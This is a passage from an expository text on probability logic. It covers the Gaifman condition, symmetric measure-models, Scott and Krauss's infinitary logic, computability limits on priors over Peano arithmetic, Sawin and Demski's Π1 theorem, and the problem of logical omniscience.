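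Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, prove that in a language with predicates only, a suitable assignment exists for any coherent quantifier-free probabilities. With function symbols, one may not exist. Suppose *f*(0) must be a natural number, but someone is certain of each of the claims that it isn't 0, that it isn't 1, and so on for every number. Each finite set of these claims has a model, so the person's quantifier-free probabilities are coherent, but *f*(0) has no value left to take. Gaifman and Snir therefore require that the probability that *f*(0) is one of the first k numbers approach 1 as k grows, and likewise for every other value of every function.

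Gaifman shares some of the credit with the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś, whose *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (Łoś, 1955) appeared nine years before Gaifman's work. But Gaifman and Snir credit Gaifman with the idea of putting arbitrary probabilities on a full first-order language, where Carnap had used one-place predicates and symmetrical probabilities. They describe Łoś's proposal as a later variant, probably meaning the theorem that Łoś presented at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1962 and discussed in *Semantic representation of the probability of formulas in formalized theories* (Łoś, 1963).

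### Symmetry with quantifiers

Gaifman also asked what happens to Carnap's symmetry requirement, under which names are only labels, once a theory can use "every" and "some". One such theory is "exactly one lamp is lit", applied to an infinite row of lamps. Symmetry gives each lamp the same probability of being the lit one. Only one can be lit, so these infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and each must be 0. The Gaifman condition then gives "some lamp is lit" probability 0, although the theory makes it certain.

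We can solve this by letting different names stand for the same thing. Suppose we toss a coin for each name, and every name that comes up heads refers to the one lit lamp. This treats all the names alike, and the theory holds. Gaifman showed that every countable first-order theory has a symmetrical measure-model if different names can stand for the same thing, but that some theories have none if they can't. For decades, nobody knew which theories have one with distinct names for distinct things. *Countable infinitary theories admitting an invariant measure* (2017) answers this question for countable languages and domains. Roughly, a theory qualifies if we can complete it so that no finite set of individuals lets us define another. The lamp theory doesn't qualify, because "the lit lamp" defines an individual without mentioning any others.

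The wiring example has a finite counterpart. In *Probabilities on Finite Models*, Fagin (1976) studied the fraction of all structures with n individuals in which a given sentence is true. With ten lamps, "every lamp has a wire to some lamp" is true in 99.0% of the possible wirings, and "there is a lamp to which every lamp has a wire" is true in 1.0%. Fagin proved that, in a language with predicates only, the fraction for any sentence approaches 0 or 1 as n grows, and that the sentences whose fraction approaches 1 are exactly the theorems of a theory that Gaifman had introduced. Counting all structures equally gives Carnap's state descriptions equal weight, so someone who starts from those weights in a language with relations is as dogmatic about general sentences as someone who starts from c\*.

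### Probability as a random choice of model

The coherence rules have an equivalent description in terms of models, which Yuan states as a theorem and credits, a little tentatively, to Gaifman. An assignment P that gives every sentence of a theory T probability 1 is coherent if and only if there is a way to draw a model of T at random such that, for every sentence A, P(A) is the chance that A is true in the model drawn. This result does not depend on the Gaifman condition.

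One direction is easy. A provable sentence is true in every model, and two sentences that exclude each other are never true in the same one, so the chances of truth in a random model obey the rules. For the other direction we need to build the random draw from the probabilities. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an online guide to a later paper on the subject, outlines how:

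1. List all the sentences of the language, and start from the theory T.
2. Add the first sentence, A, with probability P(A). Otherwise add not-A.
3. Go down the list. For each sentence B, work out its probability given everything added so far, add B with that probability, and otherwise add not-B.
4. The result, after infinitely many steps, is a random theory that settles every sentence. It is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences, and the sentences added by any finite stage have a positive joint probability, which contradictory sentences cannot have.
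5. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model. Choose one.

Suppose P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.5. The draw adds A with probability 0.7. It then adds B with probability 0.5/0.7 = 5/7 if it added A, and with probability 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 if it added not-A. In total, it adds B with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which equals P(B). The same calculation shows that the draw adds each sentence on the list with its original probability.

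This procedure draws a complete theory, and different models can make the same complete theory true. Some non-standard models, for example, agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence of arithmetic. So the probabilities of sentences determine which complete theories are likely, but they cannot distinguish between models that make the same sentences true. *Some technical remarks on topological aspects of the paper*, an online comment, states the precise result that, for a countable language, a coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution on the space of complete theories.

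Yuan points out an odd consequence of the theorem for Peano arithmetic (PA). A coherent reasoner who accepts PA and is unsure about some sentence of arithmetic is in effect unsure which model of PA is the real system of numbers. If the reasoner comes to accept that PA is consistent, they update by discarding the models in which PA is inconsistent.

### What the condition excludes

The theorem makes it easy to build coherent assignments that break the Gaifman condition. Suppose we assign probability 1 to a model in which the lamps *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub> and so on are all lit, but one more lamp, which has no name, is dark. Then "the first n lamps are lit" has probability 1 for every n, but "every lamp is lit" has probability 0, where the condition requires 1.

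Unnamed lamps also limit what can be learned from inspecting named ones. Suppose that in the earlier row, where the named lamps are all lit with probability 1/2, there is also an unnamed dark lamp with independent probability 1/2. "Every lamp is lit" then starts at probability 1/4. As more named lamps are found to be lit, this probability rises towards 1/2 but never above it, because inspecting named lamps gives no information about whether the unnamed one exists.

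Non-standard models of arithmetic also contain unnamed individuals, the infinite numbers, because arithmetic's only names are the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA" expresses PA's consistency. If PA is consistent, it proves every instance of this sentence but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, not the sentence itself. So, as with G, PA has a model in which an infinite number is an exception. Drawing this model with probability 0.3 and the ordinary numbers with probability 0.7 gives a coherent assignment in which PA's consistency has probability 0.7 and every instance has probability 1.

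The Gaifman condition requires probability 1 here, which seems right, since people who talk about "every number" mean only 0, 1, 2 and so on. First-order axioms cannot impose that restriction, but the Gaifman condition does. Its serious drawback is that it forces any assignment that gives the axioms of PA probability 1 to give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

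*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that the Gaifman condition holds whenever all models share one domain in which every individual has a name. Writers on the subject have often assumed such a domain and then imposed the condition as well. The proof uses ordinary measures on sets of models. If every individual has a name, the models in which something is F are exactly those in which *a*<sub>1</sub> is F, or *a*<sub>2</sub> is F, and so on. Because a measure is countably additive, the probability of this infinite union is the limit of the probabilities of its finite unions, which is the Gaifman condition.

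That argument needs countable additivity. Let w<sub>n</sub> be the world in which lamp n is lit and all the others are dark. Any sentence mentions only finitely many lamps, so its truth value in w<sub>n</sub> stops changing once n is large enough. Let its probability be 1 if it ends up true and 0 if it ends up false. This assignment is coherent, and every lamp in every w<sub>n</sub> has a name, yet "some lamp is lit" has probability 1 while "one of the first k lamps is lit" has probability 0 for every k. The assignment agrees on every sentence with the model in which all the named lamps are dark and one unnamed lamp is lit, so the condition rules out both.

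Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, describe the condition in much the same way for higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. They also found that it conflicts with non-dogmatism. For example, in a language whose only name is *a* and only predicate is Lit, "*a* is lit and something is dark" is consistent. But the condition makes "something is dark" exactly as probable as "*a* is dark", so the combination gets probability 0. Adding infinitely many unused names removes the problem in this language. It does not help in arithmetic, where "some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA" is consistent with PA but has to get probability 0.

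Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken non-dogmatism, so that a sentence needs a positive probability only if it is true in some model the condition allows. This looks like the better choice for anyone who wants to confirm laws, because a reasoner who gives positive probability to unnamed exceptions can never become convinced of a law by checking instances, as in the example of the unnamed dark lamp.

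The case for the condition is weaker when there are too many individuals to list. If F marks a point chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, each point has probability 0 of being F, and any finite set of points has probability 0 of containing the marked point. Under the Gaifman condition, "some point is F" therefore has probability 0, although it is certain. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge that on uncountable domains some ordinary measures violate the condition, and that assignments satisfying it can be unlike anything standard probability theory constructs.

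### Scott and Krauss: infinitely long sentences

Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named the condition and extended Gaifman's ideas in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966). They worked in a language whose sentences can be infinitely long, because "and" and "or" can join any countable list of formulas. Each formula still has only finitely many quantifiers in a row.

In such a language, "*a*<sub>1</sub> is lit and *a*<sub>2</sub> is lit and *a*<sub>3</sub> is lit and …" is one sentence. So is "every *x* is *a*<sub>1</sub> or *a*<sub>2</sub> or *a*<sub>3</sub> or …", which is false in any model with an unnamed lamp. If this second sentence has probability 1, then "some lamp is lit" has the same probability as "*a*<sub>1</sub> is lit or *a*<sub>2</sub> is lit or *a*<sub>3</sub> is lit or …". The Gaifman condition then follows from the natural rule that the probability of an infinite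 "or" is the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. This replaces a special principle about quantifiers with an ordinary rule about "or" and an explicit statement that everything has a name.

Scott and Krauss generalize models to probability systems. A probability system has a set of individuals, a collection of events and a countably additive measure that gives each event its probability. It assigns an event to a statement such as "*a* is lit", which would have a truth value in an ordinary model. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two events, "or" to their union, "not" to the complement, and "some" to the union over all individuals. An ordinary model is a probability system with only two events, the impossible and the certain.

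Assigning events to sentences keeps information that probabilities alone would lose. Suppose two lamps are each lit with probability 1/2. If one switch controls both, "*a* is lit" and "*b* is lit" are the same event, and "both are lit" has probability 1/2. If each lamp has its own independent switch, the events differ and "both are lit" has probability 1/4. Identity sentences are also assigned events, so "*a* is *b*" can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, as Gaifman's coin-tossing solution for the single lit lamp requires.

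Scott and Krauss could then apply the notions of logic to claims about probabilities. A probability assertion consists of some sentences and a condition on their probabilities, written in the algebra of real numbers. Examples are "P(A) is at least 0.7" and "P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)". A probability system is a model of an assertion if its probabilities meet the condition. A set of assertions is consistent if it has a model, and a further assertion follows from the set if it holds in all of the set's models. Fréchet's limits are an example of this, since "P(A and B) lies between 0.3 and 0.6" follows from "P(A) = 0.7" and "P(B) = 0.6". Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, and then Scott and Krauss, with this parallel between probabilistic and deductive consequence.

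An example in the style of Heifetz and Mongin, who studied a logic for reasoning about probabilities, shows that the parallel is incomplete. Consider the infinitely many assertions "P(A) is at least 1/2 − 1/n", one for each n, together with "P(A) is less than 1/2". Any finite number of these have a model in which P(A) is a little below 1/2, but all of them together have none. This cannot happen in ordinary first-order logic, where a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. That is why finite proofs are enough to reach every consequence there. Here the infinite premises entail "P(A) is at least 1/2", but no finite selection of them does, so no finite proof can derive it. A logic that permits infinite conjunctions can join the premises into one formula and draw the conclusion from it.

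Nobody can write out an infinitely long formula. A program can handle some of these formulas by storing a rule that generates their parts, but not all of them, because there are uncountably many formulas and only countably many programs. Infinitely long sentences therefore make the Gaifman condition easier to understand but no easier for a reasoner to obey. Howson would use a still more expressive language, to match the expressive power of modern probability theory.

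### Over models or inside one

All of this work concerns uncertainty about which model is the actual one. "Probability logic" can also refer to probabilities defined within a single model. Suppose a room has 100 lamps and we know exactly which 70 are lit. The chance that a randomly chosen lamp is lit is 0.7, although "lamp *a* is lit" is simply true or false. Šajda's *On Probability of First Order Formulas in a Given Model* defines probability in this way, through the sequences of individuals that satisfy a formula. The formula "*x* is lit" gets 0.7 in this room, but a sentence can only get 0 or 1 because it has no free variable for the choice of lamp to affect.

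Kuyper and Terwijn (2013), in *Model Theory of Measure Spaces and Probability Logic*, divide the literature into work on probabilities over models, which includes Carnap, Gaifman, and Scott and Krauss, and work on models with probabilities inside them, which includes H. Jerome Keisler and Douglas Hoover. Keisler and Hoover's logic replaces "every" and "some" with quantifiers such as "for at least 90% of *x*". Kuyper and Terwijn's own logic keeps "some" as it is but reads "every" as "all but a share of at most ε", where ε is a fixed tolerance. They treat the two differently because of how we learn by sampling, where one lit lamp proves that some lamp is lit but no sample proves that all are. With ε = 1/2, "everything is lit or everything is not lit" is true in every model, since either the lit things or the unlit things make up at least half.

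Łoś's theorem combines the two kinds of probability. It covers formulas like "*x* is lit" as well as sentences, and represents a formula's probability as the average, over models, of the share of individuals that satisfy it. If we are 50% sure that we are in the room where 70 of the 100 lamps are lit, and otherwise in one where 10 of 100 are, then "*x* is lit" has probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. A sentence is either true or false in each model, so the share is 1 or 0, and the average is the probability of drawing a model in which the sentence is true.

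## Can probabilities over arithmetic be computed?

Gaifman, Scott and Krauss worked out which assignments of probabilities to sentences are possible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted to know whether a machine could produce a good one. Antoine Mercier, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Elijah Spiegel, in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find two demands on inductive logic in Putnam's papers. The language should be rich enough to express the hypotheses of empirical science, and the probabilities should be accessible to whoever reasons with them. Putnam suggested treating an inductive logic as the design of a learning machine, a computer that extends the regularities it finds in data. On that view, the natural test of accessibility is whether a program can calculate the probabilities.

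The demands conflict because science needs arithmetic. "Lamp n is lit exactly when n is prime" is a simple law about an endless row of lamps. A language with only names and the predicate Lit can express each instance of the law but not the law itself. With addition and multiplication, the language can state the law in a single sentence, but it then also contains every sentence of Peano arithmetic (PA), including "P is not equal to NP", and all of these need probabilities too.

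### A row of lamps that defeats the method

Putnam's criticism of 1963 shows that computability limits learning even before anyone asks for the probability of a mathematical sentence. Take any computable method, meaning a program that receives the record of the first n lamps and outputs the probability that the next one is lit. Then set up a row of lamps to defeat it:

1. Ask the method for the probability that lamp 1 is lit. If the answer is at most 1/2, light the lamp. Otherwise leave it dark.
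2. Give the method the record of lamp 1 and ask about lamp 2. Again choose a state that the method rates no higher than 1/2.
3. Carry on in the same way for every later lamp.

The resulting pattern is computable, because a program can run the method and apply the rule. Anyone who knew the rule could predict every lamp's state with certainty. Yet the method never gives the next lamp's actual state a probability above 1/2, however many earlier lamps it has data on.

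A row of alternately lit and dark lamps is enough to defeat Carnap's c\*. With no evidence, c\* gives "lamp 1 is lit" probability 1/2, so we light it. The probability that lamp 2 is lit is then 2/3, so we leave it dark. The probability for lamp 3 is back at 1/2, so we light it, and the row keeps alternating for ever. After 101 lamps, c\* gives probability 51/103, slightly below 1/2, to the correct prediction that lamp 102 is dark. Every member of Carnap's family with a finite λ above 0 fails on the same row, because Carnap's formula counts the lit lamps and ignores their order.

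Step 1 has a technical difficulty, because a program that can calculate a probability to any desired precision still cannot always tell whether it is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. Gaifman and Snir avoid this by allowing a margin. Suppose we calculate the probability that the next lamp is lit with an error of at most 0.05. If the result is at most 0.55, we light the lamp, and the method's probability for "lit" was at most 0.6. If the result is above 0.55, we leave the lamp dark, and the method's probability for "dark" was at most 0.5. Either way, the actual state had a probability of at most 0.6. The probability of the first ten lamps is therefore at most 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.006. This bound falls towards 0 as the row gets longer, so the law that describes the whole row has probability 0.

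We can fix this failure by taking an equally weighted average of the old method and one that is certain of the missing law. After ten lamps that fit the law, the new method gives it a probability of at least 0.994. But the new method is also computable, so it fails on another row. Gaifman and Snir prove that we can improve any computable prior in this way, so no computable prior is the best one.

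A computable prior can give positive probability to every law on a list if one program can calculate all their predictions. But no program can produce a complete list of the laws with computable predictions. A list of all programs includes many that never give an answer for some lamp, and no program can remove them all. Gaifman and Snir keep these faulty programs. Their limit-computable procedure goes through every program that might calculate a prior and substitutes default values once it finds that a program fails to answer. A weighted average of the results is a limit-computable prior that gives positive probability to every sentence that has positive probability under some computable prior. Another row, which is limit-computable but not computable, defeats this prior. Gaifman and Snir describe the general pattern as a trade-off in which a less dogmatic prior has to be more complex.

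How much the argument matters depends on where the data come from. The rule for a defeating row usually refers to the method itself, and there is no reason to expect natural data to follow such a rule. A sufficiently sophisticated machine might therefore never meet the row that defeats it. The argument still rules out a single best learning machine, and the case of c\* shows that a simple method can miss something a child would notice.

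### Arithmetic as known background

Gaifman and Snir's framework meets much of Putnam's first demand. Their language consists of arithmetic plus finitely many empirical symbols, such as the predicate Lit. Every world has the natural numbers as its individuals, with the same addition and multiplication, so "13 is prime" is true in all worlds, while "lamp 13 is lit" is true in only some. The framework can also represent physical quantities, for example with a predicate R(*u*, *v*) meaning that the *u*th measurement in a sequence is less than the fraction *v*.

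A prior in this framework obeys the Gaifman condition and the coherence rules, with "provable" replaced by "true in every world". It therefore assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of pure arithmetic. The only remaining uncertainty is about which lamps are lit.

In this framework, a reasoner can inspect the lamps one after another and update on each result. The probability of any sentence in the language, however many quantifiers it has, then approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the prior gives probability 0. The reasoner may also choose which lamp to inspect next based on earlier results, as long as the inspections would eventually tell any two worlds apart.

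Two reasoners also come to agree with each other if neither gives probability 0 to anything the other considers possible. For priors definable in arithmetic, it is enough that they give probability 0 to the same sentences. The largest disagreement between the two reasoners over all sentences then shrinks to 0, even where neither of them settles on a value. If the lamps alternate and both reasoners have learned the pattern, each one's probability for "the next lamp is lit" keeps jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1, but the two probabilities stay close to each other.

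The exception for worlds of probability 0 is large. Because c\* gives the alternating row probability 0, the theorem does not cover that row, and c\* will always give probability 1 to the claim that the lamps do not alternate. It also gives probability 1 to the claim that its own probabilities will converge to the truth. Gaifman and Snir call such theorems "inner answers" because they don't justify the prior they start from. The theorems also put no limit on how long convergence takes.

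Gaifman and Snir measure a prior's complexity only by its values on elementary sentences, which are finite combinations of claims such as "lamp 13 is lit". These values determine all the others through the Gaifman condition. Gaifman and Snir call a prior definable if a formula of arithmetic can specify its values on elementary sentences to any desired precision. Tossing a fair coin for each lamp gives a prior whose values on elementary sentences are even computable, since every pattern of n lamps has probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>. Its values on sentences with quantifiers can be much harder to compute, because each block of "every" or "some" can add another limit to the calculation.

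They could not ask for more than this because Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, meaning that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If there were such a formula, we could use Gödel's method to construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula is false of that sentence's own code number. That sentence would be true exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction.

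Tarski's theorem also leads to a sentence about which every definable prior is dogmatic. Let T be "lamp n is lit exactly when n is the code number of a true sentence of arithmetic". We can write T without a formula for truth by describing how the lamps depend on one another. The lamp for "not A" is lit when the lamp for A is dark, the lamp for "every *x* is F" is lit when the lamps for all its instances are lit, and so on. T is consistent because it is true in one world. Suppose that a definable prior gave T a positive probability. A sentence A of arithmetic would then be true exactly when "T, and the lamp for A is lit" had a positive probability. We could then use the prior's definition to define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Every definable prior therefore gives T probability 0.

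Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel object that looking only at elementary sentences defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language, because no definable prior then covers the sentences of arithmetic. The objection is fair if we want a probability for an open conjecture. The framework still works as a model of someone who knows mathematics perfectly and is learning about lamps.

Recent work on computable Bayesian reasoning develops this empirical side. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, argue that computable probability theory is a good model of more realistic reasoners, and connect it with algorithmic randomness, the study of which infinite streams of data count as typical by standards that an algorithm can specify. Gaifman and Snir had made a similar link, calling a world random if it satisfies every sentence of a chosen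 class to which the prior gives probability 1. Josiah Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that, on a wide class of spaces, no computable probability measure is finitely but not countably additive, and concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for bounded reasoners.

### What the Gaifman condition costs in arithmetic

Suppose instead that a reasoner wants probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic and takes only PA for granted. The Gaifman condition then has the drawback we have already met, that true sentences must get probability 1 and false ones 0. The proof adds one quantifier at a time:

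1. Begin with sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, such as "some number below 1,000 is both even and prime". We can check these by a finite calculation, which PA can reproduce. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence alone gives them probability 1 or 0.
2. Take a sentence "some *x* is F", where step 1 already covers every instance F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. If F(k) is true, then "F(0) or … or F(k)" has probability 1, and so has "some *x* is F".
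3. If no instance is true, each has probability 0. Every finite "or" of them then also has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does "some *x* is F".
4. "Every *x* is F" is the negation of "some *x* is not F", so its probability is also 1 or 0, as it should be.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for sentences with two alternating quantifiers, then three, and so on.

This is essentially the proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, but the printed version has two slips, and correcting them does not change the theorem. Clause (ii) of its Theorem 3 gives the probability of "A or B", for mutually exclusive sentences A and B, as the product of their probabilities instead of the sum. The proof also starts from sentences of the form "some number passes this check" and treats PA as enough to settle them. PA proves the true ones, but it cannot refute "some number codes a proof of a contradiction in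 PA", so settling the false ones also requires the Gaifman condition.

A reasoner who met the condition would therefore give "P is not equal to NP" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even without seeing a proof. If arithmetic could define approximations to the reasoner's probability function P, the formula "P(A) is above 1/2" would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Arithmetic can define every computable function and every limit-computable one, so these probabilities are neither computable nor limit-computable.

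### Without the condition

Dropping the Gaifman condition allows models of PA with infinite numbers. Rule 2 then requires probability 1 only for what PA proves, and limit-computable assignments become possible. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel build one from an observation that Solomon Feferman made in 1960. They list all the sentences, start from PA, and go down the list, adding each sentence unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. This produces a complete and consistent theory. They assign probability 1 to every sentence in the theory and 0 to every other sentence. The assignment is coherent because it amounts to being certain of one particular model.

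A program can approach these values by assuming that each sentence belongs in the theory until it finds a refutation. Its guess about the first sentence changes at most once. That change can invalidate its guess about the second sentence, which may therefore change up to three times. The guess about the nth sentence may change up to 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 times.

We can get probabilities between 0 and 1 by mixing such theories. If we build one from PA and Gödel's sentence G, and another from PA and not-G, then weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give G probability 0.7. We can also satisfy the strong form of non-dogmatism, which the Gaifman condition made impossible. For every n, we build a theory with the nth sentence moved to the top of the list and give it a weight of 1/2<sup>n</sup>. Every sentence consistent with PA then has a positive probability. The mixture is still limit-computable because finitely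 many theories approximate it to any accuracy. For example, the theories after the twentieth have a combined weight of less than one in a million.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel find this unsatisfying. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast the error shrinks. A limit-computable probability has no such guarantee, so they conclude that it is as useless to finite reasoners as an undefinable one. That seems too harsh. Their theorem shows only that the guesses have a limit, and some programs may make much better guesses along the way than others. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) studies such programs for assigning probabilities to claims about computations too large to run. Garrabrant and colleagues also list computable approximation among the features they want in a good reasoner.

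The next question is whether a cleverer construction could make a coherent assignment over PA fully computable. One quick argument that it could not is that no program can decide which sentences are theorems, and all theorems must get probability 1. This isn't enough, because unprovable sentences may get probability 1 as well, so knowing the probabilities would not tell us which sentences are theorems. The proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* instead resembles the random draw of a theory in the previous section, with a search for positive probabilities in place of chance. Suppose that a program can calculate P to any precision:

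1. Take the first sentence A on the list. P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. Calculate both with ever greater precision until one is definitely above 0, and keep that sentence.
2. Let K be the conjunction of everything kept so far, which has a positive probability. For the next sentence B, the probabilities of "K and B" and "K and not B" add up to P(K), so again at least one is positive. Calculate until one of them is definitely above 0, and keep B or not-B accordingly.
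3. The kept sentences settle everything on the list. Like the randomly drawn theory, they are consistent because every finite set of them has a positive probability. They include every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0.
4. A program can decide whether any given sentence is among them by running the search that far. But by Gödel's theorem, in Rosser's form, no program can decide a complete and consistent theory that contains PA. So P is not computable.

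The search always succeeds because at least one of the two numbers is above 0, and it only has to find one that is. It never has to confirm that a probability is exactly 0. A program that only gave ever better lower bounds on P would not help, because subtracting a lower bound on P(not A) from 1 gives an upper bound on P(A), so the program could be used to calculate P.

The result depends on how much arithmetic the theory contains. The theory of addition alone is complete, and a program can decide every sentence in it, so giving true sentences probability 1 and false ones probability 0 is computable and coherent. If we instead keep PA's language but require probability 1 only for tautologies, we can treat every sentence that is not an "and", "or" or "not" of others as an independent coin toss. That assignment is computable, but it gives "2 + 2 = 5" probability 1/2.

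### Demanding certainty only about Π1 sentences

Part of the Gaifman condition might still be worth keeping. A Π1 sentence claims that every number passes some mechanical check, such as "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". A natural compromise is to require only that the probability of every true Π1 sentence approach 1 as the examples accumulate. This would be valuable because the reasoner would eventually become sure that any consistent set of axioms a machine can recognise is consistent, including its own axioms.

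Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied the compromise at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives their theorem, which concerns a program whose guesses for each sentence converge. If the limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence and the limits obey some plausible coherence properties, then some short, true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low probabilities. A Π2 sentence claims that for every number there is another such that the pair passes a mechanical check. "P is not equal to NP" has this form. The first number encodes a program and its time limit, and the second encodes a network of friends.

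A sentence about its own probability shows why. Let Z be "for every positive fraction q and every stage, some later guess for Z is below q". Z is a Π2 sentence, and because the guesses converge, it is true exactly when its limiting probability is 0. Suppose Z is false. Then there are a particular q and a particular stage after which every guess for Z is at least q. This is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies not-Z, so not-Z has probability 1 and Z has probability 0. But then Z is true, which contradicts our assumption. So Z is true and has probability 0.

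The argument uses only two coherence properties: the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and a "some" sentence is at least as probable as any of its instances. An assignment can have both properties if it is correct on Π1 sentences and gives every Π2 sentence low probability. If we impose all the coherence rules relative to PA, this no longer works, because no limit-computable assignment can then give every true Π1 sentence probability 1.

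The proof uses another sentence, R, which is about the guesses for R itself. Call a stage low if every guess for R from that stage on is below 2/3, and high if every guess from that stage on is above 1/3. R is the sentence "there is a low stage, and no stage up to and including it is high". The guesses converge, so some stage is low or high. Let s be the earliest such stage.

- If s is high, "s is high" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. PA can verify by calculation that no earlier stage is low. Together these facts refute R, so P(R) = 0. But if s is high, P(R) is at least 1/3.
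- If s is low and not high, "s is low" has probability 1, and PA can verify that no stage up to s is high. Together these facts imply R, so P(R) = 1. But if s is low, P(R) is at most 2/3.

Sawin and Demski's theorem therefore covers a different case from Gaifman and Snir's results, which concern priors that give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and are dogmatic about an empirical sentence. It also goes beyond the claim that no coherent assignment over PA is computable, because it applies to programs that only have to be right in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues cite it as the reason that the prior of Hutter and colleagues, which satisfies the full Gaifman condition, has no computable approximation. If a program can approximate a coherent reasoner's probabilities in the limit, the reasoner must give some true Π1 sentences probability below 1, even though PA proves every instance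 of them.

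## Why do the laws of probability fail a reasoner who has not finished thinking?

A limit-computable assignment becomes coherent eventually, but people have to make decisions before then. Suppose someone needs a probability for "the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is 7" and has not calculated the digit. About 1/10 seems right, but PA settles every digit of π, so coherence allows only 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the digit with 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is 7, PA proves it, and any sentence implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. An implied sentence is at least as probable as the one that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

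This result assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, that a coherent reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under this assumption, a reasoner who doesn't know that 1,000,003 is the first prime above a million is irrational, while one who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds is only ignorant. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), called this difference absurd.

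The betting argument seems to support the difference. Suppose you regard 0.10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 7, and a bookmaker has calculated the digit. If it is 7, the bookmaker buys the ticket from you and you lose 0.90. Otherwise, the bookmaker sells you the ticket and you lose 0.10. Your loss is certain in the strict sense, because the sentence "the digit is 7" has the same truth value in every model of Peano arithmetic (PA).

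A bookmaker can see from the prices alone that betting against somebody who prices both A and not-A at 0.60 guarantees a profit, but to make this Dutch book, the bookmaker has to know a theorem that you don't. A bookmaker who already knows who won a horse race can take money from bettors just as reliably, and nobody thinks those bettors irrational. Defenders of the strict rules point out that the race could have gone differently and the digit could not, but this doesn't help a bettor who can't tell the possible digits from the impossible ones without doing the calculation.

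### Thinking, and what it costs

The statistician I. J. Good addressed the problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) by requiring people to be coherent only as far as their knowledge of logic goes. In later papers he called the resulting probabilities "evolving" and then "dynamic", because they can change through thought alone. In chess, for example, the position already determines the result under best play, but a player's probability of winning can go from 0.5 to 0.9 during ten minutes of analysis in which no piece moves.

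Good's proposal permits the 1/10 for the digit but gives much less guidance on how that number should change. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis H probability 0.4 and "H and E" probability 0.3, and then finds a proof that H entails E. The two probabilities must now be equal. The scientist could restore coherence by lowering the first to 0.3, raising the second to 0.4, or moving both to 0.6, so the discovery could lower the probability of H, leave it unchanged, or raise it. Garber made this objection and added that a person who aims only to be coherent eventually need not satisfy any law of probability now. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who, until a program finishes, is certain both that it will output 0 and that it will output 1.

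The scientist's other opinions might narrow the choice. Garber suspected that the choice is settled by how strongly the scientist had expected, before the proof, that H entails E. An account that starts only when the proof arrives leaves out that expectation.

L. J. Savage, whose work had made subjective probability respectable among statisticians, raised a different complaint about the theory in 1967. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether this would lead to paradox.

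A theorem that Good published in the same year gives part of an answer. Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the person uses it well. Suppose the prize is 10 for guessing whether a digit is odd or even. Guessing at once is worth 5 on average, and calculating first is worth 10 minus the cost of the calculation, so calculating is better if it costs less than 5. This lets us say when ignorance of logic deserves criticism. Guessing was a mistake if the person could have calculated the digit for nothing, but not if the calculation would have cost 1,000.

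The paradox Savage feared returns because the person must estimate the effort and likely benefit of thinking further. Making those estimates also takes thought, as does deciding how carefully to make them. The effort is easy to estimate for digits of π, but nobody knows whether proving an open conjecture would take a week or a century. Doron Zeilberger nevertheless suggested in 1993 that mathematicians would come to quote such figures, announcing, for example, that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999 and that certainty would cost ten billion dollars. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) develops a model of fair bets on unproved statements and concludes that these "semi-rigorous" proofs would be partly subjective.

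### Possible for whom?

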